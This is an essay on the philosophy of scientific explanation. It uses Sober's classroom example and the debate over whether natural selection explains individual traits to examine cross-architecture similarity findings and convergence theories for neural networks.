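In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), Sober described a case in which the answer about the class doesn't explain the individual member. Cheng (2025) retells it in *Organismic Traits and the Explanatory Scope of Natural Selection*, while reviewing the debate that followed. A school admits children to a certain classroom only if they read at third-grade level. The admission rule explains why all the children in the room read at that level, but not why Sam, one of those children, can.

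Suppose 200 children applied and the school admitted the 30 who read well enough, including Sam. If the school had set a lower standard, more children would be in the room and some would read badly, but Sam would read just as well as he does now. To explain his reading, we would have to mention his lessons, or the grandmother who read with him every evening.

The admission rule explains why every child in the room reads well without explaining why any one of them does, because it determines only who is in the room. If we know that Sam is there, we can use the rule to predict that he reads well, even though it had no effect on his reading.

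Sober drew the same conclusion about natural selection. Selection can explain why most chameleons have long, sticky tongues, but not why a particular chameleon has one. That depends on the genes it inherited and how it developed.

### The dispute with Neander

Karen Neander objected in 1988 and again in 1995 that Sober had considered only selection in a single step. Complex traits evolve in many steps, and selection at one step affects what can happen at the next.

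Suppose a trait requires two mutations, each of which occurs in one birth in a million. Both will occur together in only one birth in a trillion. But if the first mutation is useful, selection may spread it until a million animals are born with it in every generation. The second mutation will then occur in about one of them per generation. Selection thus helps to explain why the trait exists, and Neander inferred that it also helps to explain why an individual has it.

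According to Cheng, Denis Walsh replied in 1998 that Neander had confused two claims:

- Selection explains why there is an individual in this lineage with the trait.
- There is an individual in this lineage such that selection explains why *that individual* has the trait.

Neander's argument supports the first claim, whereas Sober denies only the second.

In *The Negative View of Natural Selection*, Birch (2012) sets out Sober's argument for this denial. Imagine organisms that each have a single parent. Organism 2 has trait B and dies without offspring. Organism 3 has trait G and produces organisms 4 and 5, which inherit G. If selection had favored B instead, organism 3 might have died childless, and organism 4 would never have existed. Or organism 3 might have reproduced anyway, and organism 4 would still have had G. Organism 4 would not have had B in either case. Sober compares this to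 ordering dessert. A sweet tooth explains why the waiter brings someone a dessert, but not why it is cake rather than ice cream.

Joel Pust noticed that the argument also needs the premise that organism 4 could not have been the offspring of a different parent. Mohan Matthen rejects this premise as metaphysics that population genetics does not support. The classroom example does not depend on this premise, since Sam exists whatever the school's rule is.

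Another argument, from Bence Nanay, is that when food is limited, selection against competitors can help an animal's mother survive, and without her the animal would not exist. Helgeson (2013), in *What selection can and cannot explain*, replies that this misses Sober's point, because Sober asks why one and the same individual has its traits rather than different ones. Cheng thinks each side asks a legitimate question. One is why such an animal with such a trait exists, and selection is relevant to that. The other is why the animal, given that it exists, has this trait instead of another.

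Birch agrees with Sober about what needs explaining but disputes his test for what explains it. Sober assumes that selection explains why organism 4 has G rather than B only if different selection would have given it B. The test fails when either of two causes would prevent the alternative on its own. Suppose leaves on the line in London and a drivers' strike in Paris both prevent someone from reaching Paris. Removing only one obstacle would not have got the traveller to Paris, so by this test neither explains why the traveller is stuck in London.

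Birch argues that biology is full of similar cases. A moth is dark because its parents carried the gene for dark wings. But if predators kill every pale moth before it can breed, pale parents would have had no offspring, pale or dark. The test then implies, absurdly, that the parents' genes are irrelevant to their offspring's color.

To explain why one thing happened rather than another, Birch prefers a procedure from Strevens. It is to construct the most plausible story in which the alternative happened and list the actual events that would have had to be different. For an insect that looks like a stick to look like a leaf instead, its ancestors would have had to pass through a long series of intermediate forms. Predators would have eliminated those forms, so selection would also have had to be different. Birch concludes that selection helps explain why this insect looks like a stick.

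Cheng reports that Joeri Witteveen and Brian McLoone later rejected this argument, and agrees with them. The procedure, as Birch quotes it, counts a changed event only if it is part of the ordinary explanation of what actually happened. In the classroom example, the most plausible story in which Sam sits in that room and reads badly is one in which he had worse lessons *and* the school had a lower standard. If both changes counted, the admission rule would help to explain Sam's reading. It clearly does not, because it played no part in how he learned to read. Selection against leaf-like mutants likewise played no part in how the insect inherited its shape, although it may have helped the insect's ancestors survive and so helped to explain why the insect exists.

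Cheng nevertheless holds that Sober's claim has exceptions. In one example, an animal acquires one of two competing strains of microbe after birth, and its traits depend on which strain it gets. If selection has wiped out one strain, that selection helps explain why the animal has the trait that comes with the other. If selection had wiped out the other strain instead, the same animal would have had a different trait. Bacteria are a second example, because a bacterium can pick up a gene that selection has preserved in another species.

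Cheng's examples work because selection acted on something else, which then affected the individual. Suppose the librarian at Sam's school discards all the dull books. The librarian's choices don't explain why any one of the remaining books is interesting, but they may help explain why Sam reads so well. Cheng's examples don't refute Sober's argument in the more usual case, in which an animal inherits a trait from its parents.

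### Driven and filtered classes

The members of a class can share a behavior for two reasons. They are *driven* to it if something that acts on each of them, or a feature they all have, produces the behavior despite their other differences. The class is *filtered* if something has removed or excluded the systems that would have behaved differently.

To tell the two apart, one can ask whether a given member would differ if the supposed explanation were different. A cup of coffee would be warmer in a warmer office, but Sam would read just as well under a laxer admission rule. Xenon counts as driven in this sense, although nothing literally pushes it through the steps of the renormalization group. Its dimension and the symmetry of its order parameter are features of xenon, and if they were different, its critical exponent would be too.

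The mistake of applying a class answer to a member without checking this has a general form:

- All the members of K show behavior B because of X.
- *s* is a member of K.
- Therefore, *s* shows behavior B because of X.

Both premises can be true while the conclusion is false, because X may explain only why K has no members that behave differently. In a warehouse of struts that all carry 6,000 newtons, X may be an inspector who scrapped the weak ones. In a set of similar neural networks, X may be researchers who discarded the networks that performed badly.

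The same process can be a filter for one kind of member and a driver for another. In Fisher's argument, selection filters parents by their inherited tendencies but does not explain why a particular doe tends to have sons. The herd persists while its parents are replaced, and selection moves its sex ratio toward one half, so selection is a driver when the members are herds. Sober can therefore say that selection explains a population's sex ratio but not an individual's traits.

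A filter could also act on whole populations. If populations kept whatever sex ratio they started with and the lopsided ones died out, the survivors would all have fairly even ratios. The filter would explain why only these populations are left, but not why any one of them had an even ratio to begin with. A snapshot of the surviving populations could look the same whether lopsided ones recover or die out, so a biologist would have to follow populations over time to tell which happens.

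### What the class answer leaves out

Even in a driven class, the class answer leaves much about a member unexplained, most obviously the quantities that vary within the class. The renormalization group explains why water and carbon dioxide have the same critical exponent, but not why water's critical temperature is 647 kelvin and carbon dioxide's is 304. Those temperatures depend on how strongly the molecules of each substance attract each other.

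Fisher's argument also does not explain why a particular herd had 520 males in 1,000 births rather than 490. If each birth is equally likely to be male or female, the number of males will typically differ from 500 by about 16, so either count is unremarkable.

Some deviations are systematic. In 1710 John Arbuthnot published 82 years of London christening records, which listed more boys than girls in every year. Nicolas Bernoulli replied that the figures fit a chance of 18/35 for a boy, or about 51.4 percent. In a year with 14,000 births, that makes 7,200 boys and 6,800 girls. "About half" describes this ratio fairly, but an argument that predicts exactly half doesn't explain the 200 boys above 7,000.

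Individual years in Arbuthnot's table need another kind of explanation. The most extreme ratios are from 1659 to 1661, around the restoration of the monarchy, and christenings had dropped from about 10,000 a year to about 6,000 in the 1650s. Sober cites the historian of statistics Anders Hald, who thinks these trends point to a political explanation. If so, the extreme ratios may reflect which babies were christened and recorded in those years more than which babies were born.

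The class answer also leaves out how a system reached its present state. The hot and the iced coffee end up at the same temperature for the same reason, so we can't use that reason to work out whether this cup started hot or iced. Whether the omission matters depends on what someone wants to know. Pendergraft takes an example from the philosopher Larry Wright, in which a house burns down after a candle falls on a curtain. A general account of candles and curtains would normally be enough to explain the fire. But suppose someone had treated the curtain with fire retardant, and candles had fallen on it before without harm. Then the useful explanation is that a recent cleaning rubbed off the retardant.

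### From one member to the class

The reverse mistake is to take the explanation of one member as the reason why all of them agree:

- *s* shows behavior B because of M.
- *s* belongs to K, and every member of K shows behavior B.
- Therefore, every member of K shows behavior B because of M.

A cause that explains one member's behavior can't explain the same behavior in members that lack that cause. For example, Sam may read well because of his grandmother, while a classmate may have learned from cereal packets.

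A mechanism can help explain each member's behavior without explaining why the whole class shares it. Suppose all 200 applicants to the classroom learned to read by the same method. The method helps explain why each of the 30 children in the room reads well. But the 170 children whom the school turned away learned by it too, so it doesn't explain why everyone in the room reads at third-grade level. For that we need the admission rule. So besides finding the same mechanism in each member, one has to show that it produces the behavior across the ways in which systems of that kind differ, including in systems outside the sample.

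Charles Darwin's explanation of the even sex ratio shows how an explanation can seem to fit one species without explaining why species in general share a trait. In the first edition of *The Descent of Man* (1871), Darwin argued that if a species produces too many males, the surplus males are useless, so pairs that produce fewer males and more females will leave more descendants. Sober points out that this assumes each animal has only one mate, since otherwise an uneven ratio need not leave anyone without a partner. For a monogamous species, the argument looks like a good explanation. But Darwin knew that gorillas, chimpanzees and baboons are not monogamous, and if such species also have even ratios, monogamy cannot be the reason species in general have them. Darwin withdrew the argument in the second edition without saying why, though Sober suggests that the existence of polygamous species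 would have been a good reason.

Düsing's version shows that the argument was also misleading about monogamous species. The averages N/m and N/f are the same whether or not animals pair off, so a monogamous species would have evolved an even ratio even without monogamy. By Strevens's standard, an explanation of even a single species' ratio should therefore leave out monogamy. A biologist who studied only monogamous birds could easily miss this.

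## What cross-architecture findings report

Researchers have reported similarities between neural networks in the pictures they generate, how they group photographs and captions, a few of their individual neurons, and the geometry of their last layer. The networks differ in seed, architecture, training data or kind of input, often in several of these at once. What each finding leaves unexplained depends on which of these the researchers varied and how similar the networks were.

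Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, write that universal behaviors "clarify which phenomena call for explanation". On this view, cross-architecture findings need explaining and do not themselves explain anything. This is true of most of them, but several leave unclear exactly what needs explaining.

### The same picture from the same noise

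A *diffusion model* is a network that generates an image by starting from random noise and gradually removing it. If no more randomness is added, the starting noise determines the image. *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) reports that seven diffusion models given the same noise usually produced nearly the same image. Six were U-Nets, convolutional networks that shrink an image and then enlarge it again, and one was a transformer. All seven were trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories.

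They measured agreement with a network built to detect copied images, which rates the similarity of two pictures up to a maximum of 1. They counted a rating above 0.6 as a match and tested 10,000 samples of noise. Even the two least similar models matched on 70 percent of the samples. A simpler test counts a match when the pixels of two pictures differ by less than 15 on average, on a scale from 0 to 255. On that test, the lowest match rate for any pair of models was 68 percent. "Nearly identical" is thus a fair description of the typical result, although some of the images did not match.

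This finding raises a class question with a clear range of systems: why do diffusion models with different architectures, trained on the same photographs, turn noise into pictures in the same way? The agreement depends on the amount of training data. When Zhang and colleagues trained large models on very few photographs, the models agreed with each other because they had memorized the photographs and returned copies. With somewhat more photographs the agreement weakened, and it returned once the models had enough data to generate new pictures. This second kind of agreement is much more puzzling, though the agreement score can be equally high in both cases.

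Zhang and colleagues also had the models fill in missing parts of images. U-Nets still agreed with U-Nets and transformers with transformers, but agreement between the two types dropped notably. The difference in architecture therefore matters for this task, though it is nearly irrelevant to another behavior.

Two older kinds of image generator, generative adversarial networks and variational autoencoders, showed little of this agreement. Zhang and colleagues infer that these networks fail to capture the distribution of the training images, but this doesn't follow. The starting noise is equally spread in all directions, so rotating it leaves its distribution unchanged. Two generators could therefore produce the same pictures equally often but make each picture from different noise. Why generators produce the same pictures equally often and why they turn the same noise into the same picture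 are separate questions.

All seven models trained on CIFAR-10, so the experiment cannot show whether the choice of photographs matters. *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models* (2026) discusses it alongside a 2024 experiment by Kadkhodaie and colleagues, who trained diffusion models on non-overlapping parts of a dataset and also got very similar pictures. Both parts contained the same kind of photograph. Together, the two experiments show that changing either the architecture or the sample of photographs alone makes little difference. Neither experiment changed both at once, so they don't show whether that would also make little difference.

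### Pictures and captions

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose a much broader hypothesis, that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances.

Their main experiment uses 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and the captions that go with them. A vision network encodes the pictures and a language network encodes the captions. For each picture, one lists the ten other pictures whose representations are closest to its own, and for its caption the ten closest captions. If S and S′ are the two lists, the agreement for that item is

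|S ∩ S′| / 10,

the share of entries that the lists have in common. The average over all the items is the *mutual nearest-neighbor score*, which runs from 0 to 1. For unrelated representations it would be about 10/1,023, or roughly 0.01.

More capable language models had higher scores, but the scores only reached 0.16, which means that on average fewer than two of the ten neighbors were the same. This is sixteen times the chance level but still very far from full agreement. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a sign of major differences between the networks. The agreement to be explained is only partial. One can ask why it is higher than chance would predict, and why it grows as the networks become more capable. The second question is about a trend, so explaining why two particular networks agree would not answer it.

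This experiment does not compare architectures either. Its vision networks are all vision transformers, and its language networks, from the BLOOM, LLaMA and OpenLLaMA families, are also transformers. The networks differ in size, training data, purpose and kind of input. OpenLLaMA is a public reproduction of LLaMA, and its makers chose training data to resemble LLaMA's, so the three language families are not independent cases.

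Huh and colleagues do compare architectures in another experiment, on 78 vision networks, of which 17 are vision transformers and 61 are ResNets, a type of convolutional network. They grouped the networks by how many of 19 test tasks each could solve and measured how far the networks in each group agreed about the neighbors of 1,000 photographs. The groups that solved more tasks agreed more. But architecture varies along with other factors in this experiment. For example, 49 of the ResNets share a small architecture and a training method but were trained on different images, some of them synthetic. If the most capable group consisted mainly of vision transformers, its agreement would partly be agreement within one architecture. A cleaner test would be to train a ResNet and a vision transformer on the same images with the same method.

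The inputs used for the comparison also affect the result. Huh and colleagues found that scores rose when they gave the language networks longer, more detailed captions of the same pictures. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) gives a general reason to expect this: a representation comes from applying a trained network to particular data, so facts about the networks alone are unlikely to explain the alignment fully. Anyone asking a class question about representations must therefore specify the inputs.

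### Agreement by chance

Another popular measure, *centered kernel alignment* (CKA), compares similarities among all inputs instead of only nearest neighbors. It also runs from 0 to 1, but unrelated networks can score well above 0.

Suppose that two networks respond to each of *n* inputs with *d* purely random numbers. The expected CKA score is then about

d/(n + d).

With 1,024 inputs and 1,024 numbers per input, this is 0.5. With 8,192 numbers per input it is 0.89, even though the networks share no structure. The inflation is smaller for real networks, whose numbers are far from independent, but wider networks still tend to get higher scores. Depth has a similar effect. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers to compare and two 24-layer networks have 576, so the deeper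 networks have more chances of a high score.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, correct for both effects by shuffling. They pair each picture with a wrong caption at random, recompute the score, including the search for the best pair of layers, and repeat this many times. They then rescale the scores so that the score only 5 percent of the shuffles exceed becomes 0 and a perfect score remains 1. If that threshold is 0.5, a raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.2.

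Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language networks, following the procedure of Huh and colleagues. The correction reduced the correlation between the CKA score and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the nearest-neighbor score stayed near 0.85. The networks matched in which inputs were neighbors, but not in how far each input was from its neighbors. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on shared neighborhoods. This is weaker than the Platonic hypothesis, because two representations with the same overall geometry must have the same neighborhoods, but the reverse is not true.

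With a correlation of 0.45, some trend in the overall geometry may remain. But an explanation of why the overall geometry of networks converges would mostly have explained an effect of width and depth. Better measurement changed what there was to explain, as it did for superfluid helium, whose exponent once seemed to match that of ordinary fluids. Gröger and colleagues say the key open question is why networks converge in their neighborhoods and not in their overall geometry, which is still a question about a class of systems but a more definite one than the original.

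### Single neurons

A *neuron* in an artificial network is a unit in a layer and produces one number for each input. Gurnee and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five versions of the language model GPT-2 that differed only in their seeds. They ran the models on 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and looked for neurons in different models that were active on the same tokens. Between 1 and 5 percent of the neurons had such counterparts.

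Even with this low share, the networks could agree much more about neighborhoods. Suppose a layer has only two neurons, so that each input is a point on a sheet of paper, with the two activations as its coordinates. Rotating the sheet changes both coordinates of almost every point but preserves the distances between points. Two networks could thus have identical neighborhoods and hardly any neurons in common. Whether the five versions of GPT-2 "learn the same thing" therefore depends on whether one compares neurons or neighborhoods.

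The experiment doesn't show whether neurons recur in other architectures. If 3 percent of neurons recur across seeds, the reason could be a feature of GPT-2's design that other networks lack. Some separate evidence suggests that neurons can recur more widely. Huh and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Dravid and colleagues found neurons that respond to the same patterns in a range of vision networks.

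Comparisons across seeds provide a baseline for comparisons across architectures. Suppose a U-Net and a transformer produce matching pictures from 70 percent of noise samples. We can't judge from that figure alone how much the architecture matters. If two U-Nets with different seeds matched on 72 percent, changing the architecture would have made almost no difference, but if they matched on 99 percent, it would have made a considerable one.

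### Neural collapse

Some findings concern a specific shape rather than a degree of similarity. In 2020, Papyan and colleagues described *neural collapse*, a regularity in networks that sort inputs into classes. According to Simon and colleagues, by the end of training the last-layer representations of inputs from one class cluster tightly around their average, and the class averages form a *regular simplex*, a set of points that are all the same distance from each other. Three classes form the corners of an equilateral triangle, and four form the corners of a regular tetrahedron.

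The shape fixes the angle between classes. Draw an arrow from the common center to the average of each of the *C* classes. The arrows have the same length *r*, every two of them form the same angle θ, and together they add up to zero. The squared length of their sum is therefore

Cr² + C(C − 1)r² cos θ = 0,

so cos θ = −1/(C − 1). The angle is 120 degrees for three classes, about 96 for ten and barely more than 90 for a hundred.

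Papyan and colleagues measured neural collapse in three architectures on seven datasets, so their finding is cross-architecture in the strict sense, although all three architectures were convolutional. They were also unusually definite about what the networks have in common, specifying the shape down to the angle and reporting that the networks get closer to it as training goes on. The observation doesn't explain why a particular network approaches this shape or why networks in general do, though theorists have since derived the shape from the way such networks train.

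But neural collapse is weak evidence that networks learn the same things about the world. The angle between class averages depends only on the number of classes, so a network that recognizes ten digits and one that recognizes ten kinds of clothing approach the same shape in the last layer. In a fully collapsed network, the average for cats is exactly as far from the average for dogs as from the average for trucks.

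### Representations and predictions

Networks can also have similar representations but give different answers. *Adversarially robust* networks have learned to withstand small deliberate changes to an image. In 2022, Jones and colleagues claimed of these networks that "if you've trained one, you've trained them all", because they develop similar representations whatever their architecture or seed.

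*Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) retested this with three datasets and four similarity measures. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, representations became more alike as the networks became more robust, and the four measures gave broadly consistent results. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, only the measure based on nearest neighbors showed a significant trend.

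The networks' predictions did not converge even on ImageNet. More robust networks agreed less often, on average, on the class of a photograph, and the small differences in their accuracy could not account for this. Klabunde and colleagues traced the disagreement to the final step, which turns the last representation into a choice of class, and found that retraining this step made the predictions more alike. The question "Why are robust networks all the same?" therefore has no answer as it stands, because the networks are alike only in some respects and on some datasets.

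Klabunde and colleagues also tested whether networks rely on the same features of an image. They altered a photograph of, for example, a dog until a network represented it almost as it represented a photograph of a fish. The altered picture contains the fish features that this network uses, so a second network that relies on other features should not represent it as a fish. More robust networks agreed more on such pictures, on every dataset. Ordinary photographs are less able to show whether two networks use the same features. If nearly all the wolves in a set of photographs stand on snow, a network that responds to snow and one that responds to snouts will group the photographs the same way, except when a wolf appears without snow.

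### What varied in each case

| What is alike | What varied | What stayed the same | How alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures from the same noise | Architecture and training method | Training photographs | At least 70 percent of pictures match |
| Neighbors of pictures and captions | Kind of input, training data, purpose, size | Transformer architecture | Up to 0.16 on a scale of 0 to 1 |
| Neighbors of photographs | Architecture, training data and purpose together | Test photographs | More alike in more capable networks |
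| Single neurons in GPT-2 | Seed | Architecture and training data | 1 to 5 percent have counterparts |
| Last-layer geometry | Architecture and dataset | Sorting inputs into classes | Approaches an exact shape |
| Representations of robust networks | Architecture | Dataset and robustness, within each comparison | Depends on the dataset |

Only some of these results bear on why differences in architecture do not matter. The diffusion experiment does so most directly, since it changes the architecture and keeps the photographs the same. For the same reason, it cannot show that the agreement extends beyond those photographs. Two networks trained on the same 50,000 photographs have a great deal in common, however different their architectures look. So do networks whose training data only overlap, to a lesser degree, such as language models that have all read much of the public internet. Someone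 who counts architectures will therefore overestimate how different the networks are and how surprising their agreement is.

### Learned and learnable concepts

In research on the internal mechanisms of networks, "universality" has a further ambiguity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish two claims:

- *Universality of learned concepts*: sufficiently large networks develop the same concepts, perhaps only if they share a task or training data.
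- *Universality of learnable concepts*: people can understand the concepts that a network uses, given the right explanation, even if they don't already have those concepts.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi count the Platonic hypothesis as a version of the claim about learned concepts. If true, that claim would be something to explain about a class of systems, but its "perhaps" leaves open how widely it applies. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also note that the claim could mean either that networks end up with the same concepts or that networks acquire concepts in the same order.

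The claim about learnable concepts doesn't imply that networks share any concepts. Two networks could have different concepts, and a person could come to understand both. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that the claim about learned concepts entails the one about learnable concepts, which is correct if the systems that share concepts include human brains. If they include only artificial networks, all of them could share a concept that no person can grasp. So finding the same neuron in five versions of GPT-2 doesn't show that anyone will understand what it does.

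Inferring shared concepts from similar neighborhoods also requires a further step. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that the statistical methods behind the Platonic hypothesis cannot determine what a representation is about. Philosophers call this the *disjunction problem*. If a pattern of activity occurs for both wolves and huskies on snow, it might stand for "wolf", in which case the network is wrong about the huskies, or for "wolf or husky on snow", in which case it is right about both. A similarity score would be the same either way, so it supports the claim that two networks group these inputs alike, but not that they have the same concept of a wolf.

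### Which findings explain anything

The measurements above are facts to be explained rather than explanations, and almost all of them concern more than one system. A fact about one system would be that a certain U-Net turns a certain sample of noise into a picture of a red truck, or that the class averages in one network are 96 degrees apart. A similarity score compares two networks, and it becomes part of what needs explaining about a class of systems once someone claims that it holds across a range of networks.

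Papers that report these findings often propose explanations too, so the two are easy to confuse. The Platonic hypothesis combines a report that representations are becoming more alike with a claim about what they are converging on. Gröger and colleagues could therefore revise the report without testing the explanation. The revised report counts against explanations that predict convergence of the overall geometry, but not against those that predict shared neighborhoods.

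The reading Simon and colleagues suggest holds up, but universal behaviors clarify what needs explaining only after someone has specified the behavior, the precision and the range. They acknowledge much of this, saying that the extent of convergence and the settings in which it occurs are not fully known, and that convergence depends on the measure.

They are less cautious when they argue that behavior shared by many systems should depend primarily on the features common to all of them. A shared behavior can also come from how the systems were selected, like the good reading of the children in the selective classroom. Huh and colleagues took most of their networks from public collections. They point out that researchers often aim for human-like performance and that designs succeed partly because they suit the available computer chips. If researchers tend to abandon networks that work in unfamiliar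 ways, the published ones will be more alike than trained networks in general. Testing this would require training networks of many designs and comparing all of them, including those that nobody would have published.

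## Theories of why different networks agree

Theorists have proposed several explanations of why separately trained networks agree. As the dispute about fluids showed, an answer to the class question should name a feature that the systems share, prove that it is sufficient for the shared behavior, and prove that the remaining differences do not matter. For neural networks, an answer should also connect the proof to the networks that people use, because most of the proofs concern simplified models. No proposal so far meets all four requirements for networks of different architectures, though the proposals differ in which requirements they fail to meet.

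### Random features

The easiest case to work through is an untrained layer with random weights, whose outputs are called *random features*. Each of its *N* neurons multiplies the inputs by its own weights, adds up the results to get a number w·x, and applies an *activation function* φ to that number. A common choice, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The sign function returns 1 for a positive number and −1 for a negative one.

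The similarity that the layer assigns to two inputs *x* and *x*′ is the average product of the neurons' responses:

K = (1/N) Σ φ(wᵢ·x) φ(wᵢ·x′).

If the weights of different neurons are independent, this is an average of *N* independent random numbers. As *N* grows, the average approaches a fixed value, and the typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. The layer's *kernel* is the function that gives this value for every pair of inputs.

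To find the kernel for the sign function, we can draw the two inputs as arrows 60 degrees apart. A neuron gives them opposite signs if the line perpendicular to its weights passes between the arrows. When all directions are equally likely, this happens for 60/180, or a third, of the neurons. These contribute −1 each and the other two-thirds contribute 1 each, so the average is 1/3. The typical error is about 0.09 with 100 neurons and about 0.009 with 10,000. Two wide layers with different seeds will therefore both give a similarity of about 0.33.

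For ReLU and inputs of length 1, the corresponding integral gives

(sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)/π,

after dividing by the similarity of an input to itself. At 60 degrees this is about 0.61.

The calculation explains why networks that differ only in their random seed agree. The agreement follows from the width of the layers, the activation function and the way the weights are drawn, and does not depend on the particular weights. Even the distribution of the weights matters little. If each weight is set to 1 or −1 by a coin toss, w·x is still a sum of many independent terms, so by the central limit theorem it nearly follows a bell curve, unless a few inputs dominate the sum.

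The activation function still affects the result in wide layers. As the layers get wider, the ReLU layer settles at 0.61 and the sign layer at 0.33, so adding neurons only makes the difference between them clearer. Why different architectures share a behavior is still an open question.

A nearest-neighbor score would hide this disagreement. Both kernels fall steadily as the angle between inputs grows, so two very wide layers, one with each activation function, would rank inputs of length 1 in the same order of similarity. Their nearest-neighbor score would be perfect even though their similarity values differed. Gröger and colleagues found a similar pattern in trained networks, but this result doesn't explain it, because these layers are untrained and their shared order is just the order of the angles between the raw inputs.

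Some trained networks stay close to this case. Simon and colleagues describe a "lazy" regime in which very wide networks learn a task while their hidden representations barely change. If the output weights start much smaller, the network enters a "rich" regime, in which the representations do change. Theorists can still describe a very wide layer by its whole population of neurons without tracking each one, so the seed may again not matter. The scale of the starting weights still matters because it determines which regime the network is in.

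### Noise during training

Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, prove a much stronger result for trained *deep linear networks*, a very simple kind of network that multiplies its input by one matrix after another, without activation functions. They place each network between two fixed matrices, which represent the rest of a larger network. Each network receives the data through its own invertible transformation, which represents the difference between, say, a picture and its caption. Training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the weights after each small batch of examples. After training, every layer of one network has the same representation as every layer of another, apart from a rotation and an overall scale.

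Accuracy alone does not determine a network's representation. Suppose that an input has two independent features with the same spread, and that the correct output is four times the first feature plus the second, plus random noise. A two-layer network can multiply the features by *a* and *b* in its hidden layer, then by 4/*a* and 1/*b* in its output layer. The network predicts equally well for any nonzero *a* and *b*.

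However, the noise in the labels makes every batch push the weights around, and SGD tends to move toward weights for which these pushes are small. Their average squared size is proportional to

a² + b² + 16/a² + 1/b².

This is 19 if *a* and *b* are both 1, and it reaches its minimum of 10 at *a* = 2 and *b* = 1. If a second network receives the second feature on a scale four times as large, the same calculation gives larger values of *a* and *b*, but their ratio is still 2 to 1.

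*Weight decay* is a common technique that shrinks all the weights slightly at each step. If it selects the solution instead of the noise, the first network still stretches the features in the ratio 2 to 1, but the second stretches them equally. Ziyin and Chuang list five other things that break the agreement, including transforming the labels, giving each network some features of its own, and taking infinitely small training steps, which leaves the final weights dependent on the starting ones.

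This list is as useful as the theorem because it shows which differences matter. It also shows that the same detail can have opposite effects on different behaviors. Weight decay destroys one kind of agreement but helps produce another, neural collapse, which is the regular arrangement of classes in the last layer. According to Simon and colleagues, theorists derive neural collapse by assuming a small amount of weight decay.

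The theorem passes the first three tests for its own class. If the network is wide enough for the task, its depth, exact width, starting weights and the surrounding matrices don't matter. *Parameter Symmetry Potentially Unifies Deep Learning Theory* (2025) reports an experiment in which two deep linear networks learned from differently transformed images of handwritten digits, and every pair of layers became aligned. But the paper leaves the extension to nonlinear networks for future work. The theorem also predicts more agreement than networks in use show. Ziyin and Chuang explain that every layer in the theorem's networks ends up alike because the middle layers do little meaningful computation.

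Huh and colleagues suggested three causes of convergence: larger capacity, a preference for simple solutions, and training on many tasks. None of these applies here, since all the solutions compute the same function. Networks can therefore agree for a reason that the original hypothesis did not include.

### Deriving the representation from the task

Another group of theorems describes the representation a network must have if it does its task perfectly. A representation is *identifiable* if the data and the training objective determine it, up to some stated change such as a rotation. In *Position* (2025), Reizinger and colleagues apply such theorems to the Platonic hypothesis.

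One such result has a short proof. Suppose that a network represents an input *x* as a list of numbers f(x) and each possible answer *y* as a list g(y). It makes the probability of each answer proportional to the exponential of f(x)·g(y), as most classifiers and language models do. Compare an answer *y* with some reference answer y₀. The logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities is f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)). If networks A and B always give the same probabilities, then

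f_A(x)·(g_A(y) − g_A(y₀)) = f_B(x)·(g_B(y) − g_B(y₀))

for every input and answer. With enough sufficiently varied answers, one can solve these equations for f_A(x). The solution is f_B(x) multiplied by a matrix that is the same for every input.

The proof does not refer to the layers that compute *f*, so it applies equally to a transformer and a convolutional network. This is an irrelevance demonstration for architecture, but it assumes that the two networks make identical predictions. It doesn't explain why they would, and networks in use often don't, as Klabunde and colleagues found for robust networks. The matrix may also stretch some directions more than others, in which case even networks that predict perfectly could differ in which inputs are neighbors.

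Reizinger and colleagues describe other conditions. If nothing restricts the functions a network can compute, the data may not determine its representation. Many networks learn from altered copies of their inputs, such as cropped photographs, instead of from labels. *Position* suggests that different sets of alterations may lead to different "Platonic ideals", so the choice of alterations would be a difference between networks that matters.

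In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) prove a theorem about joint-embedding predictive architectures, or JEPAs. A JEPA is trained on pairs of related inputs to give the two inputs in each pair similar representations while keeping its representations as a whole spread out. The theorem assumes a world with finitely many states, in which each picture or caption corresponds to exactly one state. If an image network and a text network learn from pairs that relate the same states, they are solving the same problem with different inputs. If that problem has only one solution up to rotation and training fully succeeds, both networks learn the same representations up to rotation.

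The proof relies heavily on the assumption that there is a single solution. Li (2026) points out in *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous* that this assumption usually fails if the two members of each pair always show the same state. Suppose there are three equally likely states and the representation is a single number. One network could assign the states 1.22, 0 and −1.22, and another 0.71, −1.41 and 0.71. Both sets have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and both networks treat the members of every pair identically, so both achieve a perfect score. Yet the first network places the first and third states as far apart as it can, while the second assigns them the same number.

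The theorem also allows pairs that link different but related states. These links can determine which states belong close together, and Balestriero and LeCun prove that the solution is then unique under a further mathematical condition. Li's objection therefore shows that "two views of the same scene" is not enough to guarantee agreement, but it does not refute the theorem. Balestriero and LeCun also acknowledge that a caption rarely determines everything in a picture.

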